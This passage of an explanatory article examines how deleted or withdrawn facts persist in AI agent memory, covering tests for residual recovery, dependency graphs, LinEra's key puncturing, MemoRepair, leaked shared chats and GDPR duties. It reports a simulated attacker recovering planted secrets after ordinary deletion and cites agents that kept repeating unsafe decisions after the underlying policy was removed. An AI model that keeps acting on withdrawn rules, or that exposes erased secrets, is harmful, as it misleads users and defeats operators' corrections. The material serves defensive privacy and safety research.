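Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* advises developers to read the confirmation after a deletion, then search again or check the dashboard or logs. A second search would catch some failures. Until version 2.0.15, for example, mem0's command to delete all of a user's memories removed only the first page of them, about 100 in most databases, without warning that the rest remained. But searching for the deleted memory would not show whether other messages imply it or whether its text is still in the history table.

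A more thorough test starts before the deletion, on a copy of the system. The tester asks for the fact and confirms that the test can detect it. If the test can't detect the fact while it is still stored, failing to detect it afterwards is not evidence that the fact is gone.

Saleh and colleagues found this problem in their own benchmark. The prompt specified one answer format and the scoring program was written for another, so the models Mistral and Phi-3 scored zero even though their replies contained the secret in 77 and 78 of 104 cases. Testers should therefore keep the complete replies and search them for the fact, as well as reading the automatic score.

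The test questions should also vary in wording. In the experiments with Qwen 2.5 7B, one direct question recovered 68 per cent of one set of secrets and 64 per cent of the other, while a prepared script of up to ten questions recovered about 74 per cent of both. Across all the ways of asking, nearly every success came on the first question, so the gain probably came from different wording rather than from asking more questions. For the pharmacy, useful variations include brand names, a question that assumes the old fact still holds, and a request that depends on the fact without mentioning it.

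Testing on a copy also prevents the test from restoring the fact. If the assistant reveals the fact during the test, it may save its own reply as a new memory. When Qwen could save a recovered secret, the number of new sessions that revealed it rose from 64 of 76 to all 76. A filter that blocked the exact secret from being stored again prevented this increase, but the original summary still revealed it in 64 sessions.

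Besides asking questions, the tester should list the surviving memories directly, without going through the assistant's search, and look for the fact in the history table, logs, index files and backups. For implied facts, the tester can give a model the surviving items about the customer and ask what can be inferred from them. This check resembles the test of residual recovery, but nobody has labelled the evidence in advance, so the check will miss some of it.

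If an assistant still answers questions about a deleted fact correctly, the tester can put the same questions to a control assistant that has the same other memories but never received the fact. If both answer correctly equally often, the answers probably come from guesswork, general knowledge or records unrelated to the deleted message. If only the original assistant answers correctly, some trace of the fact has survived the deletion.

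A result with no failures is also weak evidence if there were few tests. If a deletion leaves something recoverable with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives the upper limit on the failure rate at 95 per cent confidence.

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

With 300 tests and no failures, $p_{\max}$ is about 1 per cent. A system that fails once in a hundred deletions would pass all 300 tests about one time in twenty. The tests of separated secrets used groups of 104, so even with no recoveries in a group after complete removal, the failure rate could be as high as 2.8 per cent.

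This holds only if the tests are independent. Asking about one deleted note in 300 ways tests that deletion thoroughly but gives little evidence about whether another customer's note was deleted successfully. To estimate how often deletions fail, the pharmacy would need to test 300 different deleted facts, preferably from many customers and conversations.

The formula also assumes that every test detects a failure when one occurs. Suppose the assistant reveals only one in five of the facts that its memory still supports, roughly as in the store of single messages after cleanup. If tests of 300 deletions then reveal no facts, they show that the rate of revealed facts is below 1 per cent, but as many as 5 per cent of the deletions could have left the fact in memory. Inspecting the surviving items makes each test more sensitive and may take less work than running five times as many tests.

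### What this means for a withdrawn answer

These experiments tested privacy, where the aim is to stop anyone from learning the deleted fact. When the pharmacy withdraws Monday's advice, it only needs the assistant to stop telling customers that the combination is safe and stop acting on that advice, even if somebody can still discover that the assistant once gave it. A copy of the advice in a history table is therefore harmless to a withdrawal if the software never gives that copy to the model, although keeping it would break a promise to erase a customer's data.

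The findings on summaries apply to both aims, because a customer profile that contains "can take both" can still shape new replies after the original answer is deleted. Mem0 also keeps the last ten messages of a session and shows them to the model when it writes new memories, so a message with the old advice could lead the model to write the deleted memory again.

Marked embeddings are much less of a concern, because the search no longer returns them and the pharmacy's own leaflet is not a secret. Backups are a bigger risk. If a server fails on Friday and the staff restore Wednesday's backup, they also restore the old leaflet and answers. The pharmacy needs to keep a list of withdrawals outside the backup so that it can reapply them after a restore.

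The results on implied facts apply only partly to withdrawn advice. If a leaflet says the medicine is safe with all vitamins and a product page lists the supplement as a vitamin, a model could work out the old advice even though neither document mentions the combination. But the pharmacy can add the safety notice, which gives the model a reason to reject that conclusion, whereas a person who wants a secret forgotten can't add a correction without mentioning the secret. The 39 to 76 per cent figure therefore does not predict how often withdrawn advice would return. Deleting every document that points towards the old advice would also make no sense, because most of what those documents say is still right.

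Passing a privacy test is not enough to show that a withdrawn rule has lost its effect. Saleh and colleagues looked for an exact code in the reply, but an assistant can follow an old rule without stating it. In experiments by Shen and colleagues, agents repeated earlier unsafe decisions even after a filter had removed the policy behind them. To test whether a withdrawn rule still has an effect, the pharmacy should give the assistant realistic requests and check how it handles them.

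Controls are more important here than for invented secrets, because the model may have learned the old advice in training. If an assistant that never stored the old leaflet also calls the combination safe in one answer out of ten, the advice probably comes from the model's weights, and deleting more stored items won't help.

Deleting too much can also hinder a withdrawal. Monday's transcript may be the pharmacy's only record of which customer received the wrong advice. If the staff erase it on Thursday, they may no longer know whom to warn.

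## Can everything derived from a withdrawn item be found and removed?

To remove everything made from the old leaflet, the pharmacy's software needs a record of what it made from what. In 1979 the computer scientist Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, which keeps such a record by storing each belief with the reasons for it. A reasoning program draws conclusions and reports each one with its reasons, and the truth maintenance system works out which beliefs still have support. When somebody withdraws a starting assumption, the system also withdraws every conclusion that depended on it, however many steps away, unless that conclusion has another complete set of reasons.

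Suppose such a program concluded from the leaflet that a customer can take both products, and then concluded that she can order both every month. Withdrawing the leaflet removes both conclusions. Another approach to revising beliefs ignores where they came from and keeps as many as it can without contradiction. It might keep the conclusion about monthly orders, because a notice about taking the products together doesn't strictly rule out ordering both.

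Doyle's method needs a reasoning program that reports exactly which reasons it used. A language model that summarizes thousands of words does not reliably report this, so the software needs a rule for what to record.

### The pharmacy's dependency graph

A *dependency graph* has an arrow from each stored item to every item the software made from it. Part of the pharmacy's graph looks like this.

```
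old leaflet          -> Monday's answer
customer's question  -> Monday's answer, note
Monday's answer      -> cache entry, note
note                 -> customer profile
allergy message      -> customer profile
customer profile     -> refill plan
```

The leaflet, the question and a message about the customer's penicillin allergy are *sources*, meaning that the system received them from outside. The rest are derived items, and each derived item's *parents* are the items with an arrow to it.

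To compute the leaflet's deletion closure, the software follows the arrows from the leaflet until there are none left to follow. The leaflet leads to Monday's answer, which leads to the cache entry and the note. The note leads to the profile, and the profile to the refill plan. The closure contains six of the eight items, all but the question and the allergy message. Deleting the closure also deletes the allergy from the profile, but the software can restore it from the original message.

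Keeping the profile because it has another parent would be a mistake. *Agentic Unlearning* (2026) describes a system that spreads deletions through such a graph but uses *reference counting* to preserve shared items. Plain reference counting deletes an item only when it has lost all its parents. The profile would lose the note but keep the allergy message as a parent, so it would stay, along with any line saying the customer can take both products. Doyle's system also keeps a conclusion that has other support, but only if the remaining reasons are sufficient by themselves. An allergy to penicillin is no reason to think that the medicine and the supplement are safe together.

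Once the software finds a derived summary, it can rewrite the summary from cleaned input, delete it, or replace it with a redaction marker. In tests of two models, *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) found that each method removed all the measured residue.

Many memory systems don't delete even the original item when asked, let alone the items derived from it. *Can Agents Forget When Asked?* (2026) found that in most of the systems it tested, a user's request to forget something changed nothing in the store. A plain RAG memory saved the request as another message. Requests that covered a whole subject or period were the hardest, because they required deletions across many entries.

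Research on removing derived items is also scarce. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues surveyed, 112 deal with recovery or removal, but almost all of these concern the model's weights. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the evidence on repairing derived items as sparse. It points out that an attacker needs only one working route, while a repair has to cover every place where the old information could become active again.

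### Everything the model saw, or only what it used?

LinEra, the system by Ameur and colleagues, can record a derived item's parents in two ways. Under the *sound rule*, the parents are all the stored items whose text was in the prompt when the model wrote the derived item, including earlier messages and retrieved memories. Under the *attributed rule*, they are only the items that seem to have contributed. The experiments used a simple version of the attributed rule, in which the parents were the three items in the prompt with embeddings closest to that of the derived item.

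The attributed rule gives a smaller and more natural graph. If only one of the 20 messages in a summary's prompt mentioned the supplement, recording all 20 as parents of a sentence about the supplement seems excessive. But the rule can miss a parent. For example, a summary of a long conversation may resemble its main subject and still contain a door code that someone mentioned in passing.

The sound rule avoids this problem because text outside the prompt could not have influenced the summary through the prompt. Ameur and colleagues formalize this as a *context-confinement lemma*. They treat the model's output as a function of its prompt, its weights and some random numbers. If the sources are independent of one another, everything outside a source's deletion closure is independent of that source under the sound rule.

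The proof takes the items in the order the model wrote them. The earliest derived item outside the leaflet's closure had no parent inside the closure, so its prompt would have been the same whatever the leaflet contained. The next item outside the closure had only unaffected items in its prompt, and the same argument applies to each later one. The argument fails at the first step under the attributed rule, because an item can have the leaflet in its prompt without having it as a recorded parent.

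The lemma leaves three limits.

- The weights may already contain the information.
- Another source may repeat the information or imply it, as the evidence messages did in the tests by Zhang and colleagues.
- Somebody may have taken a copy out of the system, such as the email to the customer's father.

Repetition is a particular problem in conversations because people respond to what the assistant tells them. If the customer writes on Tuesday, "Since I can take both, I'll have them at breakfast", the software stores her message as a new source with no parents, so it is outside the leaflet's closure even though it contains Monday's advice. The software could record the assistant's earlier answer as a parent of her reply, but this would make the closure much larger.

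The record must also cover everything that enters the prompt. If a tool bypasses the software that records parents and reads the memory directly, the graph will be missing arrows and the lemma will no longer apply.

### How LinEra makes derived items unreadable

LinEra encrypts every item and arranges the keys so that destroying a source's key also makes everything derived from the source unreadable. It starts with a secret $S$ and gives each item a random label $t$. A *pseudorandom function* $F$ combines $S$ and $t$ into a value that looks random to anyone without $S$, and for a source, this value is the key.

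$$k_{\text{source}}=F(S,t)$$

A derived item's key also depends on the keys of all its parents, which LinEra combines with a one-way function $H$.

$$k_{\text{derived}}=H(k_{\text{parent 1}},\dots,k_{\text{parent }m},F(S,t))$$

To read the refill plan, the software needs the profile's key. To compute that key, it needs the keys of the note and the allergy message, and so on back to the leaflet. If it can no longer compute the leaflet's key, it can't read any of the six items in the closure.

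The software destroys the leaflet's key by *puncturing* the secret, or replacing $S$ with a version that still gives the correct value for every label except the leaflet's. This works because LinEra generates the values from a tree of random-looking numbers. Each number yields two more through a one-way function, so anyone who holds a number can compute the numbers below it but not those above it.

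With labels of three binary digits, the tree ends in eight values. To puncture label 010, the software deletes the top number and keeps the numbers for the branches 1, 00 and 011. These generate four, two and one of the final values, so nobody can compute the remaining value, the one for 010. LinEra uses labels of 32 digits, so a puncture adds at most 32 numbers to the secret.

The puncture makes the text of every derived item unreadable, without anyone having to find the copies. A copy of the encrypted refill plan in an old backup becomes unreadable at the same moment as the copy on the server. If the pharmacy restores Wednesday's backup after a failure on Friday, the old advice comes back only as encrypted data.

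This holds only if nobody kept an earlier version of the secret. If Wednesday's backup contains the unpunctured $S$, a thief can read everything again. Ameur and colleagues suggest keeping the small secret in protected hardware and leaving only the encrypted data in ordinary databases and backups.

The formula for each derived item's key also includes a value specific to that item, so the pharmacy can erase the item without affecting its parents. If the leaflet was right but the model misread it, the staff can puncture the note's label, which erases the note, the profile and the refill plan.

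Embeddings need similar treatment, since a thief can turn some of them back into text. LinEra stores them in encrypted groups of up to 64, and each group's key depends on the keys of all its items. The software decrypts the affected groups before a puncture, then rebuilds them afterwards under new keys, without the erased items. Here the software does have to find the derived items, but only to keep the other embeddings usable. If it crashes halfway, it can recompute those embeddings from their text.

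In a test with a million items, erasing a source and rebuilding the groups took about 9 milliseconds. A search took 326 milliseconds because the software scanned every group, so a large service would need a faster index. LinEra also leaves the graph itself unencrypted, so a thief could still see how many derived items an erased message had and when the software created them.

### The test with planted secrets

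The test in which a simulated attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion also covered LinEra. Ameur and colleagues planted the secrets, such as a door code with an invented name, in ten long conversations. After erasing the messages that contained the secrets, they gave the attacker every file and the current keys.

| Method | Secrets recovered, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary deletion | 70 |
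| Separate key for each item, or for each period | 67 |
| LinEra with the attributed rule | 13 |
| LinEra with the sound rule | 0 |

Separate keys removed what ordinary deletion leaves in database files and search indexes, but not the model's own copies. The exact secret was still readable in a derived memory in 60 cases. In the table, a secret counts as recovered even if the attacker learned only its subject, for example that a message had mentioned a door code. In all 13 of the attributed rule's failures, the attacker learned only the subject.

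With the sound rule, the zero follows from the proof, so the test mainly checks that the program does what the proof assumes. The comparison also somewhat favors LinEra, because the other methods erased only the original message. An operator with a complete graph should get the same result by destroying the separate key of every item in the closure, but would have to find every item first. LinEra needs only one puncture.

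### How much else disappears

The sound rule erases items that had the deleted source in their prompt, even if the model did not use it. In an earlier run, it erased 526 items to remove 35 secrets, while the attributed rule erased 56 items.

The loss depends on how many sources each derived item was built from, directly or through other derived items. If users delete a random share $p$ of all sources, an item with $f$ sources survives only if none of those $f$ sources is deleted.

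$$P(\text{survives})\approx(1-p)^f$$

If users delete 1 per cent of messages, an item with four sources survives with probability $0.99^4\approx0.961$, so about 4 per cent of such items disappear. With 147 sources, the probability of survival is $0.99^{147}\approx0.228$, so about 77 per cent disappear.

Ameur and colleagues measured something close to this with a 7-billion-parameter model. In one set-up, the model summarised whole sessions and also read earlier summaries. In the other, it extracted facts from windows of four consecutive messages and read nothing else. The answer score, from 0 to 100, measures how much the wording of the assistant's answer overlaps with a reference answer, for questions whose supporting messages had not been deleted.

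| | Whole sessions | Four-message windows |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of sources per derived item | 181.5 | 3.8 |
| Derived items lost at 1% deletion, predicted | 77.2% | 3.8% |
| Derived items lost at 1% deletion, measured | 73.0% | 3.8% |
| Derived items lost at 10% deletion, measured | 99.6% | 32.7% |
| Answer score before deletion | 27.8 | 31.8 |
| Answer score after 1% deletion | 13.8 | 30.7 |
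| The same, after rewriting lost items | 27.9 | 31.8 |

For the average of 181.5 sources, the formula gives a loss of 84 per cent. The prediction is lower because the researchers applied the formula to each item's number of sources and then averaged the results. Items written early in a conversation have fewer sources and survive more often.

Small windows limit the loss because each source is linked to only a few derived items. In these tests, answers were also better with small windows, even before any deletion. With a smaller model, two-message and four-message windows did about equally well, and scores fell as the windows grew to eight and 16 messages. However, four-message windows needed 214 model calls, compared with 38 for whole sessions. A small window may also separate statements that belong together. If the customer names her medicine in one message and reports a side effect ten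 messages later, no small window would contain both.

The other remedy is *re-derivation*, in which the model writes the lost items again from what survives. After 1 per cent of messages were deleted, the software had to rewrite 169 sessions, which took 19 minutes and completely restored the answer score. With small windows, it had to rewrite only 57 windows. Re-derivation does not weaken the guarantee, because the new items are derived only from what survives, although a model could still infer the deleted fact from another message.

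An operator can't always choose the window. mem0 includes the last ten messages in its prompts, so one deleted message can affect every memory written shortly afterwards. When Ameur and colleagues connected LinEra to mem0 and erased two of six messages, only one of 11 memories survived. In a longer run with 60 messages, three of 130 memories survived. With mem0's default settings, applying the sound rule in effect means rewriting the memory.

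The formula also assumes that users delete messages at random. The leaflet is only one source, but the software puts it in the prompt whenever a customer asks about the medicine, so its closure could cover hundreds of customers. A company rule in the system prompt is an extreme case. If the software recorded it as a source, every derived item would have it as a parent, and erasing one old rule would erase the entire memory. Version keys therefore suit rules better than this kind of erasure does.

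### Withdrawing first and repairing afterwards

Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MEMOREPAIR*, use the same kind of graph to correct a memory while it stays in use. MemoRepair first withdraws the whole closure, so the assistant can't use any of it. It then rebuilds what it can and returns an item to use only after the new version and any rebuilt items it depends on have passed their checks.

What MemoRepair can rebuild depends on the kind of change. After a deletion, it can use only the items outside the closure. After a correction, it can also use the replacement, such as the new leaflet. After a tool changes, the facts may be the same, but the procedures that call the tool have to follow its new format.

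Rebuilding everything can be expensive, so MemoRepair chooses a set of items that maximises

$$\sum_i (w_i-\lambda c_i),$$

where $w_i$ is the value of rebuilding item $i$, $c_i$ is the cost, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily cost counts. If an item needs another rebuilt item, the set must include both. Suppose that $\lambda$ is 0.3 and every rebuild costs 10. The customer's note is worth 2, less than its weighted cost of 3. But the profile is worth 6 and needs the note, and together they bring $2+6-6=2$, so the software rebuilds both. Nothing depends on the refill plan, and if it is also worth only 2, it stays withdrawn. A standard graph algorithm, minimum cut, finds the best set exactly.

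Zhao and colleagues compared MemoRepair with six memory systems, including mem0 and Zep, none of which withdraws derived items. After a change, these systems left between 69.8 and 94.3 per cent of the affected items available. MemoRepair left none, but any system that withdrew every affected item would achieve the same result.

On records of tool use, MemoRepair rebuilt 45 per cent of the potentially repairable items after a correction and 22 per cent after a deletion. Attempting every possible repair raised these figures to only 49 and 25 per cent and used at least 1.6 times the resources. On a set of long conversations and tasks, MemoRepair rebuilt only 5 per cent after a deletion, because most derived items could not be recomputed without the deleted source.

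The benefit over leaving everything withdrawn was small, between 0.2 and 1.4 points on the researchers' 100-point scale. They calculated this score from the number of missing and outdated items each task would use, so it doesn't measure how well an assistant would complete the tasks.

Withdrawing the closure first roughly doubled the repair time, but without this step every outdated item stayed in use during repairs. For medical advice, the delay seems well worth it, since an assistant without a customer's profile can ask her again or refer her to a pharmacist.

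MemoRepair also depends on thorough checks of the items it rebuilds. When it checked only their format, 89 per cent of the bad ones passed. When it checked only their performance on earlier tasks, 30 per cent passed. None passed the full set of checks in the experiment, but Zhao and colleagues warn that passing does not guarantee an item will be correct in every future situation.

An incomplete graph is a more serious weakness. When the researchers removed 1 per cent of the arrows at random, 17.7 per cent of the affected items remained available, and when they removed 5 per cent, 61.8 per cent did. One missing arrow near the leaflet can hide everything further along. The figures are roughly those expected if finding each item depended on an unbroken chain of 19 arrows, since $1-0.99^{19}$ is about 17 per cent and $1-0.95^{19}$ about 62 per cent.

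Missing arrows would be just as much of a problem in LinEra. If the software never recorded the leaflet as a parent of Monday's answer, the answer's key would not depend on the leaflet's key, and the puncture would leave the answer readable. Recording everything in the prompt as a parent is the best protection in both systems, because the software can do it automatically. A pharmacy with years of old notes and no record of their parents can't reconstruct the graph reliably, and may have to rewrite those notes from the original conversations.

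ForgetAgent, as Ameur and colleagues describe it, deletes an item across the layers of an agent's memory and issues a receipt. Like MemoRepair, it deletes *logically*, meaning the software stops using the item but its data may survive on disk. The receipt can show that the deletion command ran, but it doesn't prevent somebody from reading an old backup. LinEra does prevent this, as long as nobody has kept an old secret.

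### Erasing a secret is different from correcting advice

If a customer asks the pharmacy to forget that she takes the medicine, LinEra is a good fit because it reaches backups that the staff can't edit. With a logical deletion, she would have to rely on the pharmacy to handle its files carefully.

It suits Thursday's correction less well, because puncturing the leaflet's label would make the staff's own record of Monday's answer unreadable. MemoRepair's order of work fits better, with the new leaflet as the replacement. The staff can keep the withdrawn versions in an archive that the assistant can't search.

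The software has to follow the same arrows in the graph whether it erases the items or archives them. One graph can therefore serve both erasure and correction, provided the software records for each request whether to destroy all the items it reaches or only withdraw them.

The two aims can conflict over the same record. Suppose the archive contains Monday's answer, encrypted with LinEra, and the customer later asks the pharmacy to forget her question. Her question is a parent of the answer, so the puncture would also make the archived copy unreadable. If the pharmacy is entitled to keep a record of its advice, it should store that record separately when it gives the advice, perhaps with only the date, the leaflet's version and a way to contact her.

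## Can an answer be withdrawn after it has left the system?

A dependency graph covers only what the pharmacy's own software has stored. Suppose that by Thursday Monday's advice has also left the system in five ways:

- The customer has a screenshot of it on her phone.
- She created a public link to the conversation and posted it in a patients' forum.
- The pharmacy sent her profile, which says she can take both products, to a company that runs a medicine-reminder app.
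- The assistant followed the refill plan and ordered both products for her.
- A language model developer collected the public page as training data.

The pharmacy can try to delete a copy of the answer, notify whoever holds it, or undo what somebody did because of it. Deleting the email would not stop the customer's father from acting on advice he remembers, and warning him would not cancel the order.

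| Copy | Can the pharmacy find it? | Who can delete, correct or reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | No | Whoever has the image |
| Shared link | Yes, if the pharmacy hosts the page | The pharmacy for its own page, search engines and archives for their copies |
| Another company's database | It can find the company, if it recorded the transfer | That company |
| Completed order | Yes, if it recorded the order number | The pharmacy or the courier, until the customer takes the products |
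| Training data | Rarely | The model's developer, before training |

### Screenshots and shared links

The pharmacy cannot search its customers' phones for screenshots of old answers, so it has to prepare for them. It could print the date and a short web address for the current advice under every answer. Someone who finds a screenshot or email months later can then check whether the advice is still current. This helps only people who check, and the customer may crop the address out of the screenshot.

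A shared link is easier to correct because the pharmacy hosts the page behind it. Replacing the page with the new advice is better than deleting it, since anyone who follows the old link then sees the warning instead of an error message. But search engines and archives may already have copied the old version.

In 2025, ChatGPT users could share a conversation through a public link and choose to let search engines find it. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won't show up on Google anymore* cites a count of almost 4,500 conversations in Google's results, some of them about mental health and relationships. OpenAI withdrew the setting on 31 July. *OpenAI will no longer let ChatGPT conversations be discoverable on Google* (Morris, 2025) reports that the company called it a "short-lived experiment". OpenAI also began working to remove conversations that search engines had already indexed, according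 to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Is Pulling Shared ChatGPT Chats From Google Search*.

The first count was far too low. 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* describes a dataset of around 100,000 indexed conversations, a figure that OpenAI did not dispute. The dataset was another copy of those conversations, so changing Google's results would not affect it.

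Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) reports that OpenAI had nearly 50,000 conversations removed from Google's index. It also found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* counts conversations from several chatbots. Together, the reports show that a conversation could disappear from Google and remain readable in an archive. Their figures come from different searches and probably overlap, so they don't show what share of the conversations OpenAI managed to remove.

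OpenAI announced the end of the setting in a public post on X. A user can't learn from a post like that whether her own conversation was in the index or an archive.

Other companies had similar problems. According to Fortune (2025), xAI's chatbot Grok did not warn users that conversations they shared could become public. Meta's AI app published shared conversations in a feed that Google indexed.

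The pharmacy can at least list every link its software created and look up each address in the main search engines and archives. It should replace its own page first, because a search engine that revisits the address will copy whatever it finds there. An archive may refuse to delete its copy, since its purpose is to keep old pages, but an archived copy with Monday's date is less dangerous than a live page that appears current.

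### Other companies, orders and training data

The pharmacy's correction to the reminder company should include the identifier of the original record so that the company's software can find it. By then, the company may have its own summaries and cached reminders. An automatic receipt proves only that the correction arrived, so the pharmacy should ask for confirmation that the reminders have changed, or test the app with an invented customer.

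The pharmacy could avoid this copy by having the app request the current advice each time. The app would then stop working whenever the pharmacy's server did, and the pharmacy would learn when each customer used the app.

The pharmacy can cancel the order before dispatch or ask the courier to return the parcel during delivery. After delivery, it can collect the supplement and refund the customer. Software engineers call such a step a *compensating action*, meaning one that offsets an earlier action. A refund returns the customer's money, but if she has already taken both products, a pharmacist can only advise her on what to do next.

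The assistant should therefore record which answer or plan led to each order. If the plan set up monthly deliveries, the staff have to stop the schedule as well as the current parcel. They should also check that they are cancelling only the supplement, because stopping the whole order could leave the customer without the medicine.

Training data is the hardest copy to trace. A website can use a file called *robots.txt* to ask automated collectors to stay away, and a developer can block particular sites. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) summarises a court filing in which OpenAI says it took data from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, subject to that organisation's robots.txt policy, and used a blocklist to filter out the publishers' sites.

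Both safeguards depend on a page's address, so they would miss the advice if the customer pasted it into somebody else's forum. They also have to be in place before training, because removing the page from a dataset afterwards affects only later models. However, if years of leaflets called the combination safe, one more web page probably makes little difference to what the model learns.

The pharmacy has more control over the transcripts it sends to its model supplier. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it does not train on business customers' data by default, and that consumers can choose in their settings whether it trains on theirs. The pharmacy should check whether its transcripts will be used for training before it launches the assistant, since a request to exclude them comes too late once the model has been trained.

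### What the pharmacy has to log

To warn customers, the pharmacy has to know who received which answer. A record of model calls is not enough, because if the model wrote Monday's answer once and the cache delivered it to 40 people, the record would show only the one call. The pharmacy needs one table of answers and another of deliveries.

```
answers:
  id=A-7731, sources=[leaflet-212 version 52],
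  rules=17, model=4

deliveries:
  answer=A-7731, recipient=C-0482, time=Monday 10:14
  answer=A-7731, recipient=C-1960, time=Tuesday 16:40
```

On Thursday the software can look for affected answers and then for the people who received them.

```
bad = answers.find(source="leaflet-212", version < 53)
people = deliveries.find(answer in bad).recipients
for person in people without repeats:
    notify(person, correction)
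```

The staff search by source when a fact has changed and by rules version when a rule has changed. They use the time of delivery to identify customers who received the old advice after the regulator published its notice but before the purge finished. These customers may need the most urgent warning, and the pharmacy may have to explain why its assistant was still giving that advice.

The search above misses any answer that the assistant drew from a customer's profile instead of the leaflet. To find such answers, the software has to compute the leaflet's deletion closure first, then search for answers made from anything in it. It should also record the answer's identifier with every shared link, order and transfer to another company.

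As with a purge by tag, the search will also find harmless answers, but a pharmacist can set these aside before any messages go out. There are usually fewer answers than deliveries, so she would read Monday's answer once even if 40 people received it.

The pharmacy has to explain in the message what was wrong and what the customer should do now. A vague message such as "Our advice about your medicine has changed" could lead somebody to stop taking a medicine they need. If a customer used the website without logging in, the pharmacy may have no address to send the message to, in which case it can only put a prominent notice on the site.

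### The privacy cost of the log

The delivery table is a list of people and the medicines they asked about. A thief, a curious employee or a party to a lawsuit could learn a lot from it, even if it contains no conversations. Deleting entries quickly reduces this risk but also limits whom the pharmacy can warn. If the leaflet was wrong for a year and customers asked about the combination at a steady rate, a log kept for 30 days would cover only $30/365$, or about 8 per cent, of the deliveries.

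Keeping contact details in a separate system would protect customers from a thief who stole just the delivery table, because that table would contain only codes such as C-0482. The pharmacy could still identify customers, since it must be able to match the codes to people.

The pharmacy could also use its sales records instead of this log and write to everyone who bought the medicine. This would miss customers who asked the assistant but bought the medicine elsewhere, and it would worry people who have never taken the supplement. For a dangerous combination, the extra warnings are probably worth sending.

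The pharmacy could also keep the answer identifiers on customers' phones. Its app could download a daily list of withdrawn identifiers and show a warning if one matched, so the pharmacy would not need to know who had received the answer. The warning would still not reach anyone who had removed the app or never had it, such as the customer's father.

### Deleted chats that OpenAI had to keep

A court order can prevent an operator from deleting logs as promised. OpenAI says it normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations permanently within 30 days. But The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles, and in 2025 the court ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted.

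The order covered consumer accounts, the Team plan and most software that used OpenAI's models through its API, but not the Enterprise or Edu plans. OpenAI says it kept the data in a separate system that only a small legal and security team could open. When a user deleted a conversation, it disappeared from her account but OpenAI still had it, so in practice the order turned deletion into a form of invalidation.

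OpenAI's duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), dated 9 October, still required the company to keep the data it had already set aside, except data from requests made in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. OpenAI also agreed to keep preserving logs from accounts linked to nearly 90 listed website domains, wherever the users were.

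The publishers also sought existing logs. On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld an order for OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms*, 2026). The publishers now wanted potentially millions of deleted chats too (Belanger, *News orgs win fight to access 20M ChatGPT logs*, 2026).

*News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that in July news publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly hiding evidence. The publishers accuse the company of destroying millions of chat histories and concealing its ability to search its logs, Crane-Newman writes in *Newspaper groups seek 'serious sanctions' against OpenAI*. Her newspaper, the New York Daily News, is one of the publishers. OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", and in August it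 denied violating a preservation order (Moreno, 2026, *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL*).

The main case was also undecided on 2 November, when Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that the publishers were awaiting a summary judgment ruling, a decision without a trial.

The search for copied articles resembles the pharmacy's search for bad advice. PayAuthors reports OpenAI's claim that its expert found 24 word-for-word reproductions in the 20 million conversations, or about one in 830,000. The publishers dispute much of OpenAI's case, and the court has not ruled on this evidence. A search for exact wording would miss paraphrases, so the pharmacy should search by answer identifier and source where it can, and test that search in advance.

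A preserved log may also be unusable for warning users. OpenAI said that it could use the preserved data only to meet legal obligations, so it presumably couldn't use those conversations to send users an ordinary correction. Customers with a *zero data retention* agreement, under which OpenAI stores neither prompts nor replies, were unaffected because there was nothing to preserve. These customers have to keep their own records if they want to trace an answer later.

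### What the GDPR requires

Article 16 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), gives people the right to have inaccurate personal data about themselves corrected without undue delay. If the customer has stopped taking the supplement, she can ask the pharmacy to correct a note that says she still takes it. The general claim that the two products are safe together isn't about her, so Article 16 probably doesn't oblige the pharmacy to correct it. It is less clear whether Article 16 covers the line "can take both" in her profile.

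Article 17, the *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')*, lets people have their data deleted in certain circumstances, such as when the organisation no longer needs the data or the person withdraws consent. The exceptions include legal obligations, freedom of expression and some public interests. If the law requires the pharmacy to keep a record of its advice, the customer can't use Article 17 to have that record erased.

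Article 17 also requires an organisation that made data public and then has to erase them to take reasonable steps to tell others who process the data that the person wants links and copies removed. Which steps are reasonable depends partly on cost and the available technology. If the customer shared the conversation, the pharmacy could argue that she published it herself. An archive that receives the request may have its own legal grounds for keeping the page.

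The foreign court's preservation order conflicted with such rights. In its published answers, OpenAI raised the question of whether the order violated the GDPR but did not answer yes or no. It wrote that it was complying because it had to follow the law, and that the demand did not fit its privacy standards. The October agreement then released most European data from the duty to preserve it.

Article 19, the *Notification obligation regarding rectification or erasure of personal data*, comes closest to a recall. An organisation that corrects or erases personal data under these rights must tell every recipient it disclosed the data to, "unless this proves impossible or involves disproportionate effort". If the person asks, it must also say who the recipients were. The pharmacy would have to inform the reminder company when it corrects the customer's profile. It can't do this if it kept no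 record of the transfer.

The duty doesn't extend to her father, because she, not the pharmacy, disclosed her data to him. It also doesn't require the pharmacy to warn the other customers who received the same wrong advice, however dangerous the mistake in the leaflet was, because Article 19 concerns corrections to personal data.

### What the EU AI Act requires

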